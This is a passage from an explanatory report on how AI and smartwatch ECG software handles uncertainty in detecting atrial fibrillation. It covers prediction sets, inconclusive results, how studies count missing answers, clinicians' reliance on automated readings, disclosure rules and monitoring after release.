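They give an example with two classes and a 90% target. One network might return a correct single class for 80% of patients, a wrong single class for 10% and both classes for the remaining 10%. Another might return both classes for 90% of patients and a wrong single class for 10%. Both meet the target, but every single-class answer from the second network is wrong. Prediction sets are also of limited use for a yes/no question such as whether a patient has AF, because "AF or no AF" gives the doctor no information about the patient.

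For abstention, Mehrtens and colleagues recommend a different procedure, which uses calibration data to look for a confidence threshold above which accuracy reaches a chosen level with high probability, for instance 95%. This again requires labelled data. As the threshold rises, fewer calibration cases remain above it, and eventually there are too few to support a strong guarantee. On tissue images, the team could guarantee much higher accuracies with 10,000 calibration images than with 1,000. The procedure also assumes that new patients resemble the calibration patients.

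### An EEG test that missed its target

In *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings*, Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested prediction sets on two tasks using a Philadelphia hospital's public collection of EEG recordings. The first task was to sort segments into six types, including seizure-related patterns, eye movements and background activity. The second was to tell normal recordings from abnormal ones. They trained the same network from five random starting points and compared four conformal methods.

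The standard method uses one threshold for everyone. A second method gives more weight to calibration segments that resemble the test data. A third sets the threshold using only the calibration segments in the cluster nearest the new segment, and a fourth uses only the new segment's nearest neighbours.

The team first pooled all the segments and divided them at random. On the six-class task, with a coverage target of 80%, the standard method covered 53% and the neighbour-based method covered 87%. Prediction sets averaged 0.90 classes with the standard method and 1.22 with the neighbour-based one. Weighting the calibration segments did not improve on the standard method. The team attributes this to the difficulty of estimating similarity between whole datasets from so many features. On the easier two-class task, the standard method met its target.

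The 53% is hard to explain, because a random split is the one setting where coverage is theoretically guaranteed to be at least 80%. Differences between patients cannot be the reason, since a random split spreads the same patients across all the sets. Similarity between segments from one patient doesn't matter either, because every segment has the same chance of landing in the calibration set or the test set. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since even with only 100 calibration segments, coverage would typically differ from 80% by about four percentage points, not 27. Chatterjee and colleagues do not explain the shortfall.

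The average set size was 0.90, so at least a tenth of the sets were empty, and an empty set always misses the correct label. Here the threshold was far too strict for the test segments, though empty sets also occur when a network is so accurate that the method can reach its target coverage without covering every recording. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports a similar result, in which one standard method left 18% of its sets empty and covered only 80.5% of the images, well below the other methods.

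Several explanations are possible. The software may have computed the threshold incorrectly or processed the calibration and test segments differently. The calibration segments may have influenced the network's training, which would have made their scores too low. Or the 53% may be an average over the six classes, so poor results on rare classes could pull it down even if the standard guarantee held.

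Measuring the standard method's coverage on the calibration segments would narrow down the cause. Its threshold is set to cover about 80% of those segments. If the software also gives 80%, the calibration and test segments must differ in some way, but if it gives 53%, the fault lies in the threshold or in how coverage is measured. Outsiders could run this check because the team used free software, and its documentation, PyHealth's *Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification*, lists the methods. Until someone does, the neighbour-based method's 34-point advantage is weak evidence for it, because the standard method may not have been working properly.

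The team then tested on patients who were new to the network. All four methods fell somewhat short of the target on the two-class task and well short on the six-class task, where results also varied widely between training runs. The neighbour-based method produced the smallest sets, which the team suggests were too small for such a large change in patients.

This failure is easier to explain, because new patients are not exchangeable with the calibration data. The design may have made it worse. The team first set the test patients aside, then divided the remaining data into training, validation and calibration sets. If the same people supplied both training and calibration segments, the calibration segments would have been unusually easy for the network, making the threshold too strict for new patients. Calibrating on a separate group of patients would be a fairer test, but it may not be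 enough. Bench and colleagues calibrated their blood pressure ranges on 45 separate patients, and the ranges still missed their target on new people.

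## Handling inconclusive results in clinical use

Smartwatch ECG apps already abstain on many recordings, so they show what happens to patients and clinics when software gives no answer.

### When a smartwatch gives no rhythm

To record an ECG on an Apple Watch, the wearer holds a finger on the watch's crown for 30 seconds. The app reports a normal (sinus) rhythm, AF or an inconclusive result. Apple's *ECG app Instructions for Use* lists three reasons for an inconclusive result. The recording may contain too much noise, often because the wearer moved or the strap was loose. The heart rate may be below 50 or above 150 beats a minute, or the wearer may have an arrhythmia that the app cannot classify.

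Other brands set narrower limits on heart rate. The upper limit is 120 beats per minute on the Samsung Galaxy Watch and 100 on the Withings ScanWatch, according to the meta-analysis *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation*. Google also uses 120 for its Fitbit app. It lists AF among the causes of a high heart rate, so a low upper limit excludes some people with AF.

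The right response to an inconclusive result depends on its cause. After a poor recording, the wearer can rest both arms on a table and try again. A wearer with a resting heart rate of 160 or a pacemaker needs a doctor or a trained reader, because an immediate repeat will rarely help. The app should therefore show why the result was inconclusive. The first version of Apple's app could report a loose strap as "inconclusive", the same result it gave for an unfamiliar arrhythmia. Apple added a separate "poor recording" result in version 2.

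### Five devices in Basel

In *Clinical Validation of 5 Direct-to-Consumer Wearable Smart Devices to Detect Atrial Fibrillation* (2023), Mannhart and colleagues compared five devices on 201 cardiology patients, 62 of whom had AF. The sensitivities and specificities below count a missing answer as an error, as described in Healio's *Manual review necessary to rule out AF in one-fourth of smartwatch ECG* (2023).

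| Device | No answer | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch 6 | 18% | 85% | 75% |
| Samsung Galaxy Watch 3 | 17% | 85% | 75% |
| Withings ScanWatch | 24% | 58% | 75% |
| Fitbit Sense | 21% | 66% | 79% |
| AliveCor KardiaMobile | 26% | 79% | 69% |

Most of the inconclusive results were due to the software's limits and not to an unreadable signal. Cardiologists could determine the rhythm in 955 of 969 tracings, or 99%. Even if all 14 unreadable tracings were among the roughly 200 inconclusive ones, the cardiologists still read about 93% of the inconclusive tracings. The study's abstract describes all 969 as inconclusive, but that cannot be right, because 201 patients and five devices give only 1,005 tracings, of which roughly 200 were inconclusive. The 969 must be nearly all the tracings.

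### Which patients get no answer

Racine, Strik and colleagues tested an Apple Watch on 734 patients in Bordeaux, many of whom had other heart abnormalities, according to The Hospitalist.

| Rhythm | Patients | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 539 | 437 | 7 | 95 |
| AF, atrial flutter or atrial tachycardia | 187 | 129 | 17 | 41 |

Poor signal quality caused 60% of the missing answers, a slow heart rate 34% and a fast one 6%.

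The second row combines AF with flutter and atrial tachycardia, in which the atria beat fast but often regularly. *Are smartwatch health apps to detect atrial fibrillation smart enough?* (2022), a press release about the study, reports that the watch identified 78% of patients with AF itself. That would be 120 of 154, so the watch would have identified only 9 of the 33 patients with flutter or atrial tachycardia. Strik attributes this to the watch relying entirely on variation in the time between beats. A regular flutter then looks normal, and premature beats can look like AF.

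Patients with AF were about 2.6 times as likely to get a wrong or missing answer if they also had a conduction delay in the ventricles, such as bundle branch block, and 2.5 times as likely if they had a pacemaker rhythm. Among people without AF, the reported risk of a false positive was 2.9 times as high with premature beats, 3.7 times with a faulty sinus node (the heart's natural pacemaker) and 7.8 times with AV block. These three ratios are very uncertain because the watch wrongly reported AF in only 7 of the patients with a normal rhythm. In the press release, "false positive" also covers missing answers.

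Heart specialists who read the watch tracings recognised AF in 97% of the patients who had it. But they also reported AF in 59 of the 580 patients without it, a group that included patients with flutter or atrial tachycardia. Human review can therefore find missed disease but also add false alarms.

Noise results can also be more common in patients who have the disease. In *Atrial Fibrillation Detection With an Analog Smartwatch*, the algorithm labelled 13% of patients with AF as "noise", compared with about 1% of those with a normal rhythm. Excluding "noise" and "other arrhythmia" results raised the sensitivity from 77% to 96%. AF itself may have caused some of the noise results by making the trace irregular, or the patients' age may have, since people over 65 had more inconclusive results.

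### How counting changes the result

Suppose 100 people with AF each record an ECG. The watch returns an inconclusive result for 20 of them and detects AF in 76 of the other 80.

| Way of counting | Detected | Out of | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out missing answers | 76 | 80 | 95% |
| Count missing answers as errors | 76 | 100 | 76% |
| Allow repeats, then count missing answers as errors | 90 | 100 | 90% |

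In the third row, repeat recordings are assumed to give 15 of the 20 people an answer, and 14 of those answers are assumed to be right. The first figure measures how reliable the watch's answer is when it gives one, the second how many patients a single recording detects, and the third how many a short series detects.

A framework proposed in November 2025 favours the third count, with up to three attempts per person. This count is closer to how people use a watch at home, where they can try again. PulseAI, which makes ECG software, funded the work and would benefit from any count that penalises rival apps for missing answers. The funding does not affect the argument for the method, but a comparison between products needs independent confirmation.

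A device's measured sensitivity can depend greatly on how a study handles inconclusive recordings. The review *Diagnostic Accuracy of Wearable ECG Devices for Atrial Fibrillation and ST-Segment Changes* describes a 2022 study by Pepplinkhuizen and colleagues of patients awaiting an electric shock to restore their heart rhythm. The Apple Watch had a sensitivity of 94.6% when patients could repeat inconclusive recordings, and 66.2% when unclassifiable recordings counted as errors.

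How inconclusive results are counted can also determine which device looks better. *Diagnostic performance of single-lead electrocardiograms from a smartwatch and a smartring* (Briosa E Gala, Sharp and colleagues, 2025) compared an Apple Watch with the CART Ring, which records an ECG from the finger, in 483 patients at three UK centres.

| | Apple Watch | CART Ring |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 20.1% | 1.9% |
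| Sensitivity, missing answers left out | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity, missing answers left out | 91.7% | 91.2% |
| Sensitivity, missing answers counted as errors | 69.1% | 84.6% |
| Specificity, missing answers counted as errors | 72.6% | 89.9% |

The watch looks slightly better than the ring when inconclusive results are excluded, but the ring is far better when they are counted. Briosa E Gala and colleagues conclude that the watch missed about one in three episodes of AF, but their figures imply that it gave no answer for about 20% of AF recordings and wrongly ruled out AF in only 11%. The difference matters because patients who get no answer know to try again, unlike those wrongly told they have no AF.

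### Answering more recordings

Different software can also reduce the number of inconclusive results. Chemaly, Cellier and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence–based electrocardiogram analysis improves atrial arrhythmia detection from a smartwatch electrocardiogram*, ran a deep neural network on Apple Watch tracings from 400 patients in a hospital's heart-rhythm department. The network classified 99% of tracings, compared with 78% for Apple's app. It detected 91% of atrial arrhythmias with a specificity of 95%, while the app detected 61% with a specificity of 97%.

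A higher answer rate helps only if the added answers are right. If a watch answers 780 of 1,000 recordings and gets 39 wrong, its error rate on those answers is 5%. A network that does equally well on those 780 and answers another 210 would add about 10 errors if it were right on 95% of the new ones. At 70%, it would add 63 errors and more than double the total. The added recordings are probably harder than average, since the watch could not classify them.

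The overall results of Chemaly and colleagues are good enough to rule out very poor performance on the added tracings, but they do not give the error rate on those tracings alone. The comparison also favors the network because it covers "atrial arrhythmias", a broader group than AF, the only arrhythmia that Apple's app is designed to identify. The margin of error on the app's sensitivity, 44% to 75%, is so wide that the figure probably comes from about 40 patients with an arrhythmia, while the network's seems to come from more than 100.

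The ring answered 98% of recordings and was about as accurate on them as the watch was on the 80% it answered, which gives some support for answering more often. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Clears AI to Fix Wearable ECG Flaws*, reported in November that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared software for this purpose, PulseAI's AI model for wearable ECGs. Hospitals considering such a model should ask for its error rate on the recordings that the watch's own app left unclassified.

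### Who reads the rejected recordings

The EQUAL trial in the Netherlands, reported in January 2026, had a team to review its recordings. The researchers assigned 437 people aged 65 or older at raised risk of stroke to six months with a smartwatch or to standard care (*Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch*, 2026). They found new AF in 21 of the 219 people with a watch and in 5 of the 218 without one.

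Participants recorded an ECG when they had symptoms or when the watch alerted them to an irregular pulse. Two trained cardiac nurses reviewed each tracing within 24 hours and discussed suspected arrhythmias with a supervising cardiologist, according to TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients*. If the cardiologist confirmed an arrhythmia, the team phoned the patient. Of the 37 people with at least one tracing initially labelled AF, only 20 had it. Everyone with a confirmed diagnosis started an anticoagulant, so without this review another 17 people might have taken one needlessly.

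The participants sent a median of 21 tracings each. That suggests a total of very roughly 4,600, or about 220 for every person diagnosed.

A second trial from the same month gave patients more say in which recordings were reviewed. The American College of Cardiology's *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow Up Post AFib Ablation* (2026) describes the trial, which followed 168 people after a procedure to treat AF. Those with a watch recorded a median of 170 ECGs in a year but sent a median of only 1.9% for review, or about three each. The watch left a third of the recordings unclassified. Recordings that patients marked with symptoms had 16 times the odds of showing AF, so symptoms are a useful guide to what to send, but they are not sufficient for screening because 57% of the episodes found in EQUAL's watch group caused no symptoms.

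Reviewers need training in reading single-lead tracings. In *Accuracy in detecting atrial fibrillation in single-lead ECGs*, Weidlich, Mannhart and colleagues (2023) asked 450 doctors and medical students each to read up to 50 tracings from ten of the Basel patients.

| Readers | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologists | 72% | 92% |
| Internal medicine residents | 68% | 86% |
| Medical students, years 4–6 | 54% | 65% |
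| Medical students, years 1–3 | 44% | 58% |

The readers could also answer "inconclusive", which counted as an error. They did so for 22% of tracings, about as often as the devices did, whereas two cardiologists in the main Basel study could read 99%. With only ten patients, a few difficult tracings could have lowered everyone's score, but the study still gives reason to doubt that every doctor can interpret the tracings that the software can't. Practice probably helps, since the 107 people who read all 50 tracings had a median accuracy of 60% on the first five and 80% on the last five.

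### The workload of a clinic

A clinic that follows 200 patients, each making 170 recordings a year as in the trial after AF treatment, receives 34,000 recordings a year. Suppose staff read every rejected recording and every "AF" answer, 5% of answers are "AF", and each reading takes two minutes.

| | 20% rejected | 40% rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected recordings | 6,800 | 13,600 |
| "AF" answers to confirm | 1,360 | 1,020 |
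| Total to read | 8,160 | 14,620 |
| Hours a year | 272 | 487 |

The higher rate adds more than 200 hours of reading. Such an increase is realistic because the rejection rate of Barandas and colleagues' ensemble nearly doubled on the recordings from Georgia. A clinic that plans its staffing around the maker's rejection rate could fall behind within weeks, and rejecting a recording does little to protect the patient if nobody reads it for a month.

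Automatic repeats would save much of this time. If a second attempt gave an answer for half of the rejected recordings, the 40% clinic would have the same reading load as the 20% clinic. Nurses can also do most of the reading, as they did in EQUAL, and pass only suspected arrhythmias to a cardiologist.

### How clinicians respond to the software

Many doctors say they distrust automated ECG readings. *Contrasting Attitudes Towards Current and Future AI Applications for Computerised Interpretation* (2024) reports interviews with 23 clinicians in the UK's National Health Service, some of whom recalled teachers telling them to ignore the printed diagnosis. Experiments suggest that the printed diagnosis is hard to ignore.

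Novotny, Bond and colleagues, in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals in the Interpretation*, had 30 junior hospital doctors read the same 100 ECGs three times, at four-week intervals. Half the doctors were training in cardiology and half in other specialties. One round had no automated diagnosis, another gave a single diagnosis that was wrong half the time, and a third gave four that always included the right one. The trainee cardiologists accepted 31% of the wrong single diagnoses, and the others accepted 42%. Both groups accepted nearly 90% of the right ones.

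The doctors did better with four suggestions than with none, but this is weak evidence for the prediction sets described earlier, because the four always included the right diagnosis and picking from a list is easier than writing down a diagnosis unaided. A real prediction set can contain just one wrong class, and these doctors were wrong most often when they were shown a single incorrect suggestion.

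Records from ordinary care show a similar tendency. In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, software in Swedish primary care wrongly reported one of these rhythms in 89 of 988 patients. Doctors failed to correct 36 of the 89 errors (40%), and 12 patients received anticoagulants they did not need. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* examined 159,630 ECGs. Doctors changed about 30% of the automated readings, and less experienced doctors changed fewer than mid-career doctors did.

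Experience reduces the effect of wrong advice but doesn't remove it. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

Showing doctors how confident the software is might help them decide when to disagree with it. Knoery, Bond and colleagues tested this in *SPICED-ACS* with 91 clinicians, who judged whether each of 36 ECGs showed a STEMI, a heart attack that raises the ST segment. Most of the ECGs came with an invented "certainty index for a STEMI" that was low (0–20%), medium (30–60%) or high (80–100%). The percentages below are calculated from the study's counts and odds ratios.

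| Stated certainty of a STEMI | Readings | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None shown | 727 | 79% |
| Low | 815 | 81% |
| Medium | 906 | 75% |
| High | 814 | 65% |

Knoery and colleagues conclude that showing clinicians an index improved their accuracy, but by the study's own counts, clinicians were right on 74% of readings with an index and 79% without one. The published odds ratio of 1.063 may have the two groups reversed.

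The results also do not show that the index did harm. The totals suggest that every clinician saw the same 8 to 10 ECGs at each level, so the "high" ECGs may have been harder. A fair test would show the same ECG with different indices to different readers. The wording was also ambiguous, since "certainty for a STEMI: 5%" could mean that the computer doubts its diagnosis or that it is nearly sure there is no heart attack. There is therefore no good evidence yet that a stated confidence helps doctors catch wrong ECG readings. Until there is, it seems safer for software to withhold a doubtful answer than to print it with a low percentage.

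### What makers must disclose

In the United States, regulation 21 CFR 870.2345 covers ECG software sold without a prescription. The labelling must describe situations in which the software may not perform as expected, summarise the clinical testing and explain how to interpret the results. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires a device's instructions for use to state its performance characteristics, its remaining risks and the circumstances in which people should not use it. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires makers of high-risk systems to state the accuracy users can expect and any known circumstances that could affect it, but applies this duty to medical devices only from August 2027.

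None of these provisions expressly requires makers to publish the share of recordings left unclassified. Apple's instructions give a sensitivity of 98.5% and a specificity of 99.3% "in classifiable recordings", from a trial of about 546 people. They list what can make a recording inconclusive but not how often this happens. According to Apple's support page, inconclusive results may be more common in real use than in the trial. A buyer who reads only the accuracy figures would not expect the 69% sensitivity that Briosa E Gala and colleagues measured when they counted every recording. Regulators could fix most of this problem by requiring makers to report accuracy both for classifiable recordings and for all recordings, along with the rejection rate for each reason.

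### What to monitor after release

A hospital can track the rejection rate from the first day and should break it down by device, clinic, software version and reason. In the study by Carter and colleagues, a single average could have hidden the filter setting behind most of the rejections.

Signal quality helps explain a change in the rejection rate. If rejections rise and quality falls, the likely cause is a loose strap, worn electrodes or a new sensor. If quality stays the same, the patients or the software have probably changed. The hospital should also track how often the software gives each answer, because the software can fail while the rejection rate stays steady. In Bench's test with heavy noise, the surge in "AF" answers would have revealed the failure, although the confidence did not.

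Accuracy is harder to monitor because people have to read recordings. Staff already read the rejected recordings and those labelled "AF", so the errors they miss are among the confident "no AF" answers. At the 20% rejection rate, the clinic in the workload example would have 25,840 confident "no AF" answers a year. Reading a random 300 of them would take about ten hours. If the readers found AF in three, the estimated miss rate would be 1%, with a plausible range of 0.2% to 2.9%, or about 50 to 750 missed recordings a year. This estimate is rough but good enough to reveal a serious failure, and the clinic can add to the sample every month.

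The readers should give their own answer before they see the software's, or they may repeat its mistakes. Some of the sampled patients should also have a 12-lead ECG during the watch recording, because even cardiologists missed more than a quarter of the AF tracings in the Basel survey. The doctors interviewed for *Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* were cautious about whether the benefits would appear in everyday practice, and the study recommends tracking alerts, referrals and extra tests as well as accuracy. A clinic should decide in advance who has the authority to stop using the software's answers and which changes will require it, such as a doubling of the rejection rate or a miss rate above 2%.
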